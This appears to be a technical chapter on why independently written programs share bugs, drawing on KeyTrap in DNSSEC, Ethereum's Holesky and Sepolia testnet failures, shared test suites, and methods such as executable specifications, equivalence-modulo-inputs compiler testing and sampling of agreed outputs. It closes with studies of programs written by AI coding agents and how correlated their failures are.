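A clear rule can also have dangerous results even when every team implements it correctly. In *The Harder You Try, The Harder You Fail*, Heftrig, Schulmann and colleagues (2024) found such a flaw in DNSSEC and named it KeyTrap.

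The Domain Name System, or DNS, translates names such as example.org into numerical addresses, and programs called *resolvers* look up the translations for users. DNSSEC adds digital signatures so a resolver can check that an answer comes from the domain's owner. A domain may have several keys at once, for example while its owner is replacing an old one. Each signature therefore includes a *key tag*, a 16-bit number computed from the key, to help the resolver pick the right key.

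There are only 65,536 possible tags, so two keys can have the same one. Since 1999, the standard has therefore required a resolver to try every key with the matching tag until one verifies the signature. In 2013, another document recommended that resolvers also try every signature before giving up. Both rules were meant to keep websites reachable when a single key or signature is faulty.

An attacker can exploit the two rules by registering a domain, generating many keys with the same tag, and adding many invalid signatures that refer to that tag. With k keys and s signatures, the resolver makes k × s checks before it concludes that the answer is invalid. In their main experiment, Heftrig and colleagues put 582 keys and 340 signatures into one response, which requires 197,880 checks. The attacker only has to get the resolver to look up one name, for instance by sending an email that links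 to an image.

On a single processor core, one such response stopped each resolver from answering anyone else for this long:

| Resolver | Time stalled |
|---|---|
| BIND9 | 16 hours 17 minutes |
| Unbound | 16 minutes 54 seconds |
| Akamai CacheServe | 3 minutes 6 seconds |
| Stubby | 3 minutes 4 seconds |
| PowerDNS | 2 minutes 50 seconds |
| Knot | 51 seconds |

Microsoft's Windows Server was also vulnerable, and Cloudflare, Google, OpenDNS and Quad9 confirmed that their public resolvers were too. Some programs on the researchers' full list share code (one diagnostic tool uses BIND9's validation logic), so the list has fewer separate implementations than names. BIND9 had contained the vulnerable code since August 2000 and Unbound since August 2007. The researchers reported the vulnerability to the vendors in confidence on 2 November 2023.

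KeyTrap is not strictly a shared bug, because every resolver eventually and correctly reported that it could not validate the answer. A tester who compared only outputs would have seen no difference. Comparing running times would have helped a little, but the tester would mostly have noticed inefficiencies specific to each resolver rather than the problem they shared. BIND9 was slowest because it searched the whole list of keys again each time it needed the next one, and Unbound was slow because it repeated the entire job five times after the first failure. Even with the repeats turned off, Unbound stalled for 176 seconds.

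Every implementation that complied with the standard was vulnerable to KeyTrap. Knot was affected least, but only by accident, because its buffer held only 126 keys and so it could not process the whole attack. Its developers regarded the limit as a bug and fixed it in the same version that added protection against KeyTrap.

The vendors could protect their resolvers only by departing from the standard. Akamai's first fully effective patch accepts at most four keys with the same tag and stops after 16 failed checks. Departing from the standard in this way causes almost no problems in practice. Among the million most popular domains, the researchers found only two whose keys had matching tags, and neither had more than two such keys. But tests derived strictly from the standard would now report a fault in every patched resolver.

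People had seen part of the danger earlier. A speaker at a 2019 meeting of network operators had raised concerns about matching key tags, and a student project had tried to build an attack that used them. Nobody succeeded, so vendors did not treat matching tags as a practical threat.

The same paper contains a better example of a shared response to ambiguity than the one in RFC 5280. A parent domain authenticates a subdomain's key by publishing a hash, a short fingerprint of the key. Heftrig and colleagues found the standard unclear about whether a resolver must compare all the hashes with all the matching keys, but every resolver they tested did so. A single response could therefore make a resolver calculate about 1.8 million hashes, and two such responses a second were enough to block 98% of other users' queries. Developers were free to choose differently, but none did, probably because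 the neighbouring rules called for trying everything.

### Inherited code

When two programs contain the same code, a single mistake in it gives both the same bug, as with the LLVM back end that two C compilers apparently shared. If developers fix the original code but not a copy, such as tropicSSL, comparing the two can reveal the bug. Programs that call the same library all have its bug until they update to a fixed version.

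Shared code tends to make programs agree in details that the specification does not determine. In the KeyTrap experiment, Akamai's resolver, PowerDNS and Stubby all stalled for nearly three minutes, which Heftrig and colleagues attribute to similar cryptographic implementations. BIND9 and Knot followed the same rules with different code, and BIND9 took about 1,100 times as long, although Knot had fewer keys to process. Similar running times are therefore a reason to look for common code, but identical final error messages are not evidence of it.

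Unrelated teams can take the same shortcut, as those of wolfSSL and MatrixSSL apparently did, so similar code does not prove copying. Version histories are better evidence because they usually show where a piece of code came from and when.

### The Holesky failure

Programs with different code can also fail together because of their configuration, which is the data that developers supply, such as addresses, limits and dates. This happened on 24 February 2025, when Ethereum's developers activated an upgrade called Pectra on a test network named Holesky.

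Each Ethereum node runs two programs. An *execution client* processes transactions, while a *consensus client* decides which chain of blocks is the right one by following the votes of *validators*, participants who have deposited money as a guarantee of good behaviour. With Pectra, execution clients had to collect new deposits from a particular contract, a program stored on the blockchain. The contract's address differs on each network. According to Galaxy's *Ethereum All Core Developers Execution Call #206 Writeup*, three of the five teams had not set the correct address for Holesky.

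The three clients, Geth, Nethermind and Besu, did not all use the same wrong address. Some clients used the address from Ethereum's main network, while others had no setting for Holesky and fell back on an all-zero address (Beiko and Havel, 2025, *Holešky Pectra Incident Post-Mortem*). Geth's developers write in the Ethereum Foundation's *Pectra Testnets Incidents Reports* that they had set no deposit address for Holesky. Besu used the main network's address when no other was supplied, according to ETH Daily's *Besu Postmortem On Deposit Addresses*.

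The mistake did no harm until somebody made a deposit. Clients with the right address then found the deposit, while clients with either wrong address found none. Each block includes a hash of the requests, such as deposits, that clients are supposed to have found. The error messages that Beiko and Havel reproduce show that the disputed block contained the hash of an empty list. The two wrong addresses produced the same wrong output because a client that looks at any wrong address finds no deposits.

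Erigon and Reth worked correctly, according to EthStaker's *Holesky invalid block* (2025), and the network split between them and the other three clients. The first sign of trouble was a series of "invalid block" errors from the nodes that were working properly, while the faulty clients reported no errors. Seri-Levi's *The Pectra Holesky Incident* recounts that developers found the cause within an hour and soon published corrected versions.

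By then, well over half of the network had voted for the invalid block, because most validators used one of the three faulty clients. The block had become part of a checkpoint that consensus clients treat as settled for the time being, and those clients ignore any block that does not descend from the latest such checkpoint. Even validators with corrected software therefore had difficulty returning to the valid chain. The network could not finalize any new blocks for two weeks, until 10 March. So many validators were then waiting to leave that developers could no longer test some of Pectra's features on Holesky, and they started a new test network instead.

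Besu's team traced the mistake partly to the specification, EIP-6110, which defined the new way of handling deposits but gave the contract's address only for the main network. The team also pointed out that nobody had a way to check one client's configuration against another's. It recommended that a client stop with an error when a setting is missing, rather than use a default. Developers have since begun adding a command that reports a client's configuration, so that operators can catch a mismatch early.

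Besu's developers also suggested that all execution clients work towards one shared configuration. A single correct file for all five clients would have prevented the Holesky failure. However, Erigon and Reth rejected the invalid block because their developers had entered the address separately. If all five clients read the same incorrect file, no disagreement between them would reveal the error. More people would presumably check a shared file, which may well make the risk worthwhile, but they would have to check it against something other than the clients.

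### A second failure nine days later

On 5 March the developers activated Pectra on another test network, Sepolia, and many clients failed again even though they now had the right address. According to van der Wijden's (2025) *Sepolia Pectra fork incident recap*, Sepolia's deposit contract restricts who can make deposits by requiring a special token, so each deposit also produced a record of a token transfer. Geth tried to read this record as a deposit, but the record was 32 bytes long instead of the required 576, so Geth reported an error and began to produce empty blocks.

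The Ethereum Foundation's *Sepolia Pectra incident* (2025) states that the deposit contract kept many execution clients from including transactions, and it lists new versions of all five clients. The affected clients had evidently all assumed that everything the deposit contract records is a deposit. That assumption is true on the main network, so the failure could not have occurred there. Van der Wijden connects the error with the logic in EIP-6110, so that specification is the most likely common cause.

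Developers identified the cause within minutes and restored normal service the same day. A shared bug that makes programs report errors and produce empty blocks is much easier to deal with than one that makes them accept a wrong answer, because people can notice it even when every implementation fails in the same way.

### How shared tests affect joint failure

Many developers test their programs with a common *conformance suite*, such as x509-limbo, which is a fixed set of tests with expected answers. They fix the bugs that the suite catches, but it leaves the same behaviors untested in every implementation. These gaps don't create bugs, though they determine which bugs from other causes survive.

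*The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* (Popov and Littlewood, 2004) extends Eckhardt and Lee's model to cover testing. In the original model, θ(x) is the proportion of possible programs that fail on input x. Let θ_t(x) be the proportion that still fail on x after their developers have run a test suite t and fixed every failure it revealed. Different suites reveal different faults, so θ_t(x) depends on t, and ζ(x) is its average over all the suites the developers might have used.

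If two teams choose their suites separately, their programs still fail independently on any particular input:

P(both fail on x) = ζ(x)²

If both teams use the same suite, the probability is the average of θ_t(x)² over the possible suites. By the definition of variance, this equals

P(both fail on x) = ζ(x)² + Var_t(θ_t(x)).

The variance is zero only if every suite is equally effective for that input, which Popov and Littlewood consider unrealistic. Using the same suite therefore makes joint failures more likely than using separate suites of the same quality, because a shared suite that misses a fault in one program also misses that fault in the other.

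To see the size of the effect, suppose that 10% of untested programs fail on some input because of one characteristic fault, and that 90% of test suites expose this fault in any program that has it.

| Testing | One given program fails | Both programs fail |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.1 | 0.01 |
| A separate suite for each program | 0.01 | 0.0001 |
| The same suite for both programs | 0.01 | 0.001 |
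| Both suites for both programs | 0.001 | 0.0001 |

Each program is as reliable in the second row as in the third, but joint failures are ten times as common when the programs share a suite.

The last row shows that sharing tests can still help. If the teams pool their suites and each runs all the tests, the two programs fail together no more often than they would with separate suites, and each program on its own fails only a tenth as often. Popov and Littlewood also argue that when tests take a lot of effort to write and little to run, it makes sense to run all of them on every version. For certificate validators and compilers, running another test takes almost no effort. The risk is in replacing several teams' own tests with one common suite, because the faults it misses then survive in every implementation.

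The result applies when both programs come from the same population. If the teams use deliberately different methods, a covariance replaces the variance, as in Littlewood and Miller's model, so sharing a test suite could even make joint failures rarer. Popov and Littlewood do not know under what conditions this would happen. They also assume perfect testing, in which developers recognise every failure and fix it without adding new faults.

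They suggest treating other kinds of shared information in the same way. If one team discovers an ambiguity and the project's managers send a clarification to every team, the clarification works like a common test that covers a small part of the input space. A wrong clarification makes every program fail on the inputs it concerns.

### Gaps in real test suites

The disagreement over Ethereum's pairing function shows a gap of this kind. Ethereum has a similar function for another elliptic curve, BN256, where the same mistake about the point at infinity is possible. The clients' common tests already covered that case for BN256 but not for the newer curve, and Nethermind's error remained until an outsider reported it. Only Nethermind had misread the note, so the clients did not share the bug, but the tests would have missed the same error in all of them.

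Testing tools can also inherit gaps from the data they start with. Transcert alters existing certificates, and its creators started with 1,005 that the frankencert developers had prepared. None of these contained the extension that limits which websites an authority may vouch for, so transcert tested none of the rules about it. It covered 120 of the 459 rules that Nie and colleagues extracted from RFC 5280, and missed 165 because the starting certificates lacked the necessary fields or values. It would have missed any bugs in those areas in all five libraries, however long it ran.

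### The selection effect

Differential testing runs the same tests on every implementation, and it removes bugs confined to one implementation much faster than bugs they all share. Suppose a group of implementations contains 100 bugs, of which 90 affect one implementation each and ten affect every implementation in the same way. A testing campaign finds 80% of the 90, and the developers fix them. It finds none of the ten, because they produce no discrepancy. This leaves 18 bugs in single implementations and ten shared ones. The software has far fewer bugs, but the shared portion has risen from 10% to about 36%.

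| Single-implementation bugs removed | Single bugs left | Shared bugs left | Shared portion |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90 | 10 | 10% |
| 80% | 18 | 10 | 36% |
| 90% | 9 | 10 | 53% |

The change is larger for someone who relies on one program and uses another to check it. With three implementations, each starts with 30 bugs of its own and the ten shared ones, so a quarter of its bugs are shared. After the campaign, each has six of its own and the same ten, so 63% are shared. If all bugs cause failures equally often and the unshared ones almost never coincide, comparison with a second program would expose three-quarters of the first program's failures before the campaign, but only three-eighths afterwards.

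In the extreme case that Knight described, exhaustive comparison of two programs leaves only identical failures. Popov and Littlewood point out that the pair would then be no more reliable than either program alone.

A falling number of discrepancies is therefore poor evidence that few shared bugs remain. The bug reports from such a campaign are also a biased sample, because a bug shared by all the implementations can be reported only if it has a conspicuous effect, such as a crash.

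Tests with expected answers do not necessarily have this effect. Knight and Leveson suspected that ordinary testing catches unique mistakes more easily than shared ones, and Bishop's model shows when that would be true. Let s(i) be the probability that a team makes mistake i. On average a program then contains Σs(i) faults, and two programs have Σs(i)² faults in common, so the shared proportion is

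β = Σs(i)² / Σs(i).

For example, suppose there are 100 rare mistakes with s = 0.02 and ten popular ones with s = 0.3. On average, each program has five faults and the two programs have 0.94 faults in common, so β is about 19%. If both teams use the same tests, and these remove popular and rare mistakes at the same rate, β doesn't change. If each team's tests remove an independently chosen random half of its faults, β falls to about 9%. β rises only if the tests remove the rare mistakes first, approaching 30% in this example.

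To check whether real tests are more likely to find mistakes that few programs contain, Bishop looked for a link between how often a fault causes failures and how many programs have it. Random tests find a fault sooner if it causes failures more often. Bishop found little sign of a link in the contest programs or in a preliminary look at the launch interceptor data. This counts against Knight and Leveson's suspicion, though Bishop describes the evidence as limited. The selection effect is better supported for differential testing, because a bug's chance of detection there depends directly on how many implementations lack it.

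### Deliberate copying

Developers sometimes adopt another program's behaviour knowing that it departs from the specification, as GnuTLS's developers did when they dropped their key usage checks. When one implementation dominates, its behaviour can become the practical standard, and a program that follows the specification instead looks broken to its users.

Separate teams can also deliberately depart from a standard under the same pressure. Nie and colleagues found that OpenSSL, mbed TLS and GnuTLS all accept certain certificate chains that include the trusted root, although under RFC 5280 the root should not be part of the chain. The developers explained that many misinformed users include it anyway. Such departures are usually the easiest shared errors to explain, since the reason appears in a bug report, a code comment or a developer's reply. They are harder to remove because the developers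 do not regard them as bugs.

### Telling the causes apart

An investigator can trace a shared bug by first checking the code and its history. If the faulty lines descend from a common source, that explains how the programs acquired the bug. If they do not, the specification may be the source. To test this, the investigator can give the relevant passage to programmers who have seen none of the implementations. The bug should reappear in some of their programs if it came from the specification, but not if it came from copied code. If the programmers who make the mistake defend their answer when somebody points it out, the passage is probably ambiguous. If they recognise the mistake at once, the rule is clear but easy to get wrong. If every new program follows the rule correctly and still behaves dangerously, as with KeyTrap, the rule needs to change.

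An investigator can check whether shared tests let a bug survive by comparing inputs that the suite covers with similar inputs that it omits. If the implementations handle the covered inputs correctly and fail on the others, a gap in the suite helps explain why the bug survived, but something else must have introduced it.

The Holesky failure shows that a shared bug can have more than one cause. The wrong addresses differed, so the three teams had not all copied the same constant. A complete list of addresses in EIP-6110 would probably have prevented the failure, as would clients that refused to start without an address, or a test that compared the clients' configurations. The gap in the specification made the mistake likely but not inevitable, since the developers of Erigon and Reth worked from the same document and entered the right address.

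## How can a bug that every implementation shares be found?

To find a bug that every implementation shares, a tester has to check the implementations against something other than each other. This might be a fresh reading of the specification, a property that correct outputs must have, a proof, or a program with a different history. All of these have exposed errors that ordinary comparison would miss, but any of them can also repeat the implementations' mistake.

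### Tests that come with answers

The most direct approach is to work out the right answer from the specification before running the test. Sun and colleagues used a script to do this for names in certificates. A tool called RFCcert does it for certificate validation more generally. It extracts rules from the internet standards, uses symbolic execution to generate test values, and assembles them into certificates.

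*RFC-directed differential testing method of certificate validation in SSL/TLS implementations*, a patent on the method, describes what happens next. Each certificate has an expected verdict and a reason for it. If a library's verdict differs from the expected one, the tester has found a bug, and the reason helps explain it. The method also gives each library a conformance ratio:

conformance ratio = (verdicts that match the expected ones / certificates tested) × 100%

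Suppose five libraries all wrongly accept the same 30 certificates out of 1,000 and are right about the rest. Comparing the libraries would show no discrepancy, but RFCcert would give each a ratio of 97% and identify the 30 certificates. The list is more useful than the ratio, because the ratio depends on how many of the certificates test the broken rules.

The expected verdicts depend on the extracted rules. If an extracted rule misstates a sentence the same way the libraries' developers misinterpreted it, the expected verdict is wrong too, and every library passes. RFCcert also cannot test a rule that it fails to extract or to turn into a certificate. For example, its certificates missed 85 of the 120 rules that transcert covered.

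### A specification that can judge any certificate

RFCcert's answers apply only to the certificates it builds. *On Re-engineering the X.509 PKI with Executable Specification for Better Implementation Guarantees* (Debnath, Chau and Chowdhury, 2021) instead turns a widely used part of RFC 5280 into a program, CERES, that can check any certificate chain.

They read the standard by hand and separated the rules about a certificate's format from the rules about its contents. A parser enforces the format. The other rules became logical formulas. For example, a certificate that uses extensions must be version 3, which the format stores as the number 2, and a key usage extension must permit at least one of nine possible uses. For the key usage extension, the two rules together become:

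key usage is present → (version = 2 and key usage ≠ 000000000)

CERES passes these formulas and the certificate's values to a *solver*, a program that determines whether a set of conditions can all be true at once. The certificate complies if they can. Otherwise, the solver returns a set of conflicting conditions, which identify the broken rule. Debnath and colleagues also used the solver to look for contradictions among the rules and found none for chains of one to ten certificates. This check does not catch a misreading that is consistent with the other rules.

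They then compared CERES with OpenSSL, GnuTLS and mbedTLS on 2 million real certificate chains and 2 million frankencerts. On the real chains, all four programs gave the same verdict 99.09% of the time. But all three libraries accepted 12,613 chains that CERES rejected. Differential testing of the three libraries would have discarded all of these chains.

The frankencerts produced no such cases, because mbedTLS rejected all 2 million and left no chain that all three libraries accepted. About 95% of the frankencerts contained badly formed data, often random bytes where an extension should have been, so a library that lacks a check will often reject them anyway.

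Some of the faults that all three libraries tolerated in real certificates break explicit rules. For instance, the libraries accepted empty lists where RFC 5280 requires at least one entry, and names that contained an empty string. The two most common of these faults were an email address stored in an outdated type of string, which CERES found in 28,378 certificates, and a serial number of 0, which it found in 11,162.

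The serial numbers are a doubtful case. Debnath and colleagues acknowledge that RFC 5280 is inconsistent about which serial numbers it allows. They interpret it as requiring conforming certificate authorities to issue numbers above 0, although they had set out to encode only the rules for validators. The libraries may have been right to accept these certificates, so the figure of 12,613 is a count of disagreements with one reading of the standard, not of confirmed bugs. When the team reported its findings, GnuTLS's developers promised to fix the problems, while the developers of OpenSSL and mbedTLS replied that the problems did not affect security.

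CERES will miss a shared bug if its creators misread a rule in the same way as the libraries' developers. The creators say that their interpretation is not the official one. Two of the three had also worked on SymCerts, so agreement between the two projects about a rule is weaker evidence than agreement between unrelated teams. The team built CERES with two different parsers, which gave identical results on all 4 million chains. But the same people wrote both from the same reading of the rules, so the match shows that the parsers are equivalent, not that the reading is right.

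CERES does not check hostnames or whether an authority has revoked a certificate, and it treats every non-RSA signature as valid. It takes about half a second per chain, 11 times as long as mbedTLS, but this hardly matters for testing.

### The specification as one more version

CERES required its researchers to interpret the standard themselves. JEST, the JavaScript tool from Park and colleagues, automates most of this work, which is possible because the JavaScript standard describes much of the language as numbered steps.

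The declaration `class A {}` shows how the method works. JavaScript stores the class as an object with three properties, and a program can list their names in order. JEST runs the declaration on the executable specification, which returns the order "length, prototype, name". It then adds a check for that order to the program and runs the program on four engines. Google's V8 passes the check, but GraalJS, QuickJS and Moddable XS fail it because they return "length, name, prototype".

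Since most of the engines failed, JEST reports a probable bug in the specification. It then ranks the standard's algorithms by how many failing and passing tests used each one, to show where to look first. The order in the 2020 edition was indeed a mistake, and the language's committee had already corrected it in the draft of the next edition.

Comparing only the four engines would also have revealed a discrepancy here, but the other three would have outvoted V8, the only engine that followed the published text. V8's developers changed the order after Park and colleagues reported it.

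In total, the team found 71 bugs. After checking them by hand, they counted how many engines had failed in each case:

| Engines that failed the test | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bugs in engines | 38 | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Bugs in the specification | 0 | 0 | 10 | 17 |

In the 17 cases where all four engines failed, they probably agreed, so comparing them would have revealed nothing. These failures came from errors in the specification, and the engines' behavior was sensible. The method's rule for assigning blame was right every time. No engine bug affected more than two of the four engines, which suggests that developers of different JavaScript engines seldom misread the specification in the same way.

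That evidence covers only what the team tested. The generated programs reached about 88% of the relevant statements in the standard, slightly fewer than the official conformance suite reached. The team also dropped every program that V8's syntax checker rejected, so JEST would never have run a valid program whose syntax every engine wrongly rejected.

The standard is also an imperfect reference because a language's maintainers sometimes change it to match the implementations when the two disagree. This is often sensible, since existing programs depend on what the implementations do. But once the maintainers write a shared mistake into the standard, implementations that make the mistake will pass tests derived from the standard.

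### Relations between outputs

A tester who cannot work out the right output may still know how two outputs should be related. The Gregorian calendar repeats every 400 years, which is 146,097 days, so adding that many days to 1 January 1801 must give 1 January 2201. A date library that treats every fourth year as a leap year counts three extra leap days and returns 29 December 2200. This check needs only one library, so it can find the bug even if every library shares it.

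However, the relation can contain the same mistake. A tester who also believes that every fourth year is a leap year might require that adding 1,461 days always moves a date forward by four years. Every faulty library would pass this test, and a correct one would fail it for dates shortly before 1900.

Le, Afshari and Su, in *Compiler Validation via Equivalence Modulo Inputs*, found a relation that works for compilers. Two programs P and Q are *equivalent modulo inputs* for a set of inputs I if

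P(i) = Q(i) for every i in I.

Two programs that produce the same output on one input may behave differently on any other. An easy way to make such a pair is to run a program on one input, note which statements never execute, and delete some of them. The output on that input must stay the same, because the deleted statements never ran. But the compiler must produce code that works for every input, and it may optimise the shorter program quite differently.

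The tool Orion first compiles a program with optimisation turned off, runs it, and records the output and the lines that executed. It then makes about eight variants by deleting randomly chosen statements that did not run. It compiles each variant at several optimisation levels and compares the results with the recorded output. A different result indicates a miscompilation, which Orion can find without a second compiler.

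One of the bugs came from a program in GCC's own test suite. The program passes some three-byte structures to a function, which checks their contents and aborts if they are wrong. Every compiler the team tried handled it correctly. The calls to abort never ran, so Orion could delete some of them, which made the function short enough for Clang to copy it into the code that called it. One of Clang's optimisations then combined the separate bytes of a structure into a single four-byte read. A later optimisation treated this read as undefined because it went past the end of the structure, and left out the instructions that filled in the values.

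In 11 months, the team reported 147 bugs that developers confirmed as new, 79 in GCC and 68 in LLVM. Of these, 95 made the compiler produce wrong code. Csmith had already tested both compilers heavily, so the method finds bugs that comparing compilers had missed. The total does not show how many bugs the two compilers shared, because Orion tests each compiler separately.

The pointer program that GCC and Clang both miscompiled shows how the method could expose a shared bug. When x comes directly after y in memory, neither `if` body runs, and both compilers wrongly gave x = 0. If a tester deletes the two unexecuted bodies, the remaining program stores 15 in x and prints it, which either compiler should get right. The output would then change from 0 to 15, so a tester with only one of the compilers would know it had made a mistake. This is an illustration, not one of Orion's results, and the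 tester would also have to make sure the variables stayed in the same places in memory.

Orion cannot find an error that affects a program and all its variants in the same way. The recorded output comes from the same compiler, so if the compiler's front end implements a rule of C incorrectly, the recorded output is probably wrong too. The compilers that disagreed about the comma operator did so even with optimisation turned off. If all of them had produced the same wrong result, deleting unexecuted code would not have revealed it.

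Orion is also limited by the programs it starts with. All but four of the team's 195 bug reports came from programs that Csmith had generated, and the tool handled only integer arithmetic. It therefore could not have found the floating-point error that Cuoq noticed in both GCC and Clang.

### Proof

A proof can cover every input, while a test covers one or, with luck, a family of similar ones. CompCert, for example, comes with a proof that its main stages preserve the meaning of the program it compiles. Yang and colleagues tested it with Csmith for about six years of processor time, looking for wrong output.

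The six bugs found in CompCert's front end were all in code that the proof did not cover. One affected the comparison `-1 <= (1 && x)`. The right-hand side is always 0 or 1, so the result should always be 1, but CompCert produced code that returned 0.

Two other bugs came from the formal description of the PowerPC processor. When a function starts, an instruction reserves memory for it and stores the amount in a 16-bit field. CompCert generated the value −44,432, which does not fit. The description omitted the field's limit because CompCert's developers had assumed that the assembler, a separate program that handles the final step, would catch such values. It did, so no faulty program resulted.

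Yang and colleagues found middle-end bugs in every compiler they tested except CompCert. Le and colleagues later tested CompCert with Orion, less intensively than GCC and LLVM, and also found no bugs in its verified parts.

These results are better evidence about the kinds of mistake that Csmith and Orion find most easily than about mistakes that CompCert might share with other compilers. CompCert's proof shows that the compiled code agrees with a formal description of C, and people wrote that description after reading the same standard as everybody else. If they misread a sentence in the same way as the developers of GCC and Clang, the proof would still succeed, and all three compilers would agree on the wrong output.

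Partly in response to the front-end bugs, CompCert's main developer extended the proof to cover integer promotion, the conversion rule at issue in the split vote. The proof can now guarantee that CompCert applies the rule as formally described, but it cannot show whether the C standard applies the rule to the result of a comma operator.

### Seven ports against one original

Another program can also expose a shared bug if it has a different history. *WFDB-x* (Sameni, 2026) describes a case in which seven new programs agreed with each other, disagreed with an old one, and seemed to be right. WFDB is a format for medical recordings such as electrocardiograms. Its original software is a package of C programs whose earliest functions date from 1983. Sameni directed an AI coding assistant, Claude Opus 5.5, to translate the package's library and 33 of its tools into Python, C++, Rust, Julia, R,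 MATLAB/Octave and Kotlin.

Each port had to reproduce the expected results on 1,098 test cases, most of which came from a version of the C programs with deliberate corrections. It also had to match the unmodified C programs on another 877 cases in a "legacy" mode. All seven ports passed every test. Sameni then ran the ports and the C programs on random recordings with random options. When only some of the ports differed from the C programs, the error was in those ports. When all seven agreed but differed from the C programs, the error was in the C code, which had read uninitialised or freed memory, or had let an integer overflow.

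The seven implementations that agreed against the eighth gave the right answer, but they were not independent. The assistant translated every port from the same C source and used the Python version as a template for the rest. When Sameni later changed the design, separate sessions of the assistant updated the ports from one written specification. If an error turned up in one port, the assistant corrected it in every port that had it.

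In 20 of the test cases, the ports agree by construction. The C programs crashed on these cases or gave machine-dependent results, so Sameni recorded one port's answer and required the other six to match it.

The evidence that the C programs were at fault came from examining the code, but the disagreement with the ports showed where to look. A C program that reads uninitialised memory gets whatever value happens to be there, and a translation into another language will usually not reproduce that value. One port would therefore probably have exposed most of these faults. The other six mainly helped to rule out a mistake in that port.

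An ordinary mistake in the C program's logic would have been much harder to find, because a faithful translation copies it. The package's sorting program, for example, can lose annotations, the labels that mark events such as heartbeats. If a user writes annotations at times 5, 0 and 3, the resulting file contains only the first. Sameni noticed this and corrected it in the ports' normal mode, but deliberately kept it in legacy mode. In that mode, eight programs in eight languages produce the same file, with two annotations missing.

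Agreement among related programs adds little evidence that their answer is right, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose that one port gives a wrong answer and that each of six others independently repeats it with probability 0.9. All six then repeat it with probability 0.9⁶, or about 0.53. If we assume that programs always agree when the answer is right, the agreement of all seven only about halves the odds that the answer is wrong. Agreement from a single program of separate origin, which would repeat the mistake with probability 0.1, cuts the original odds to a tenth. The six related ports would provide evidence at least as strong only if each repeated the mistake no more than about 68% of the time.

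WFDB has an independent implementation, wfdb-python, which another group wrote from the format itself instead of translating the C code. It computes checksums differently from the C package, so comparing the two reveals a disagreement that seven faithful ports of the C code would never have produced.

### Choosing implementations by ancestry

A tester choosing programs to compare should therefore first work out how many separate code families they come from. Version histories, copyright notices and build files show which programs share code. For example, the nine small validators that Chau and colleagues examined fall into four families, so a tester with room for four programs should take one from each.

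Speed and completeness matter less in a program used for comparison than in one meant for ordinary use. CERES is too slow for a web browser, and Frama-C is an analysis tool, not a compiler, yet each exposed problems shared by faster, better-known programs. A tester can run such a program on a small share of the inputs, including some on which all the others agree.

The choice of method should also depend on the suspected cause of the shared bug. Deleting unexecuted code is a good way to look for faulty optimisations but a poor way to look for misread rules. To find those, someone needs to read the specification afresh. If a rule is itself harmful, as in the KeyTrap case, no method that assumes the specification is correct will reveal the problem.

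### Checking a sample of agreed outputs

McKeeman's analyser discarded every test on which the compilers agreed. A tester can instead keep a random sample of those tests and check each output against a source other than the compilers, such as a result worked out by hand from the specification. This gives an estimate of how common shared bugs are, and it does not require a theory of where they come from.

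Let q be the proportion of agreed outputs that are wrong. The probability that n random checks all find correct outputs is

(1 − q)ⁿ.

To show with 95% confidence that q is below 1%, the tester needs enough checks that a clean sample would be unlikely if q were 1% or more. This means choosing n so that 0.99ⁿ is at most 0.05:

n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.99 ≈ 298.1

The tester therefore needs 299 checks without a single error. At five minutes each, they would take about 25 hours. A useful approximation is that the number of checks is 3 divided by the rate to rule out, so stricter limits quickly become expensive:

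| Rate of agreed errors to rule out | Clean checks needed for 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 |

If the tester wants a plan that allows for one error in the sample and still supports the 1% limit, it needs 473 checks.

The data from Debnath and colleagues suggest that a sample of this size can be useful. GnuTLS accepted 1,078,827 of the real chains, so the number that all three libraries accepted can be no higher. The 12,613 chains that only CERES rejected therefore make up at least 1.17% of the chains that all three accepted. A random sample of 299 accepted chains would have had about a 97% chance of including at least one of them. A tester who read those certificates carefully against RFC 5280 could have discovered, without building CERES, that the libraries were ignoring some of its rules, or at least that the standard was unclear.

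The calculation assumes that the tester recognises every error in the sample. A tester who recognises only half of them needs 598 clean checks to support the same 1% limit. If the tester shares the developers' misunderstanding of a rule, no number of checks will be enough. It therefore helps if the tester has not worked on any of the implementations and works out each answer before seeing the agreed output.

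The limit also applies only to the kind of input in the sample. A clean sample of real certificates shows little about certificates an attacker has designed. For example, the shortcut that wolfSSL and MatrixSSL shared would almost never cause an error by chance but is easy to exploit.

Even without an attacker, a shared bug can be too rare for a random sample to find. A date library that treats every fourth year as a leap year gives the wrong next day for only three of the 146,097 dates between 1800 and 2199. If every library had this bug, 299 random checks would have less than a 1% chance of finding it. A tester who also checked one agreed output for each exception in the calendar's rules would find it almost at once. Targeted checks do not bound the overall error rate, so the tester should keep their results separate from those of the random sample.

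## Do programs written by different AI models fail independently?

Programs written by different AI models often fail on the same inputs, just as programs written by different people do. Three studies from June and July 2026 found this, but they reached different conclusions about how much mixing models or programming languages helps. Researchers can now run such experiments on a much larger scale than in the 1980s because a language model can write thousands of versions of a program cheaply.

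### The launch interceptor experiment with coding agents

Ron and colleagues repeated Knight and Leveson's 1986 experiment with *coding agents* in place of students. A coding agent is a language model with software that lets it edit files, run code and correct its own mistakes. They used five agent systems (Cursor, Claude Code, Codex, Gemini and OpenCode) with 23 models, and asked each combination for one version each in Python, Rust and Pascal, for a total of 69. Each agent received the original specification, 15 sample inputs with their outputs, and a function for comparing numbers to limited precision.

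As in 1986, each version had to pass 200 random tests, and 48 did. Among the other 21, the required program was never delivered in 12 cases, crashed immediately in five and gave a wrong output in four. The team then ran the 48 versions on one million random inputs and counted failures the way Knight and Leveson had, but with a new reference program.

More than half of the versions, 27, never failed, while the worst failed on 10,469 inputs. Two or more versions failed together on 429 inputs, but only about 115.36 such inputs would be expected if the versions failed independently (z = 29.20).

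### One mistake in 18 programs

The observed number is 3.7 times the number expected if the versions failed independently, compared with ten times in 1986. But this ratio doesn't show how many versions failed on each input. The published totals imply that 18 of the 48 versions failed on the same 419 inputs, and that two others failed together on ten more.

The results of voting support this reading. Ron and colleagues formed every possible group of three versions, 17,296 in all, and found that 5,452 groups had at least one majority failure. If 18 versions share the same failures, the number of groups that contain at least two of them is

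(18 × 17 / 2) × 30 + (18 × 17 × 16) / 6 = 4,590 + 816 = 5,406.

The other pair also causes a failure in each of the 46 groups that contain it, which brings the total to 5,452. By comparison, at most eight of the 27 student programs failed on any one input.

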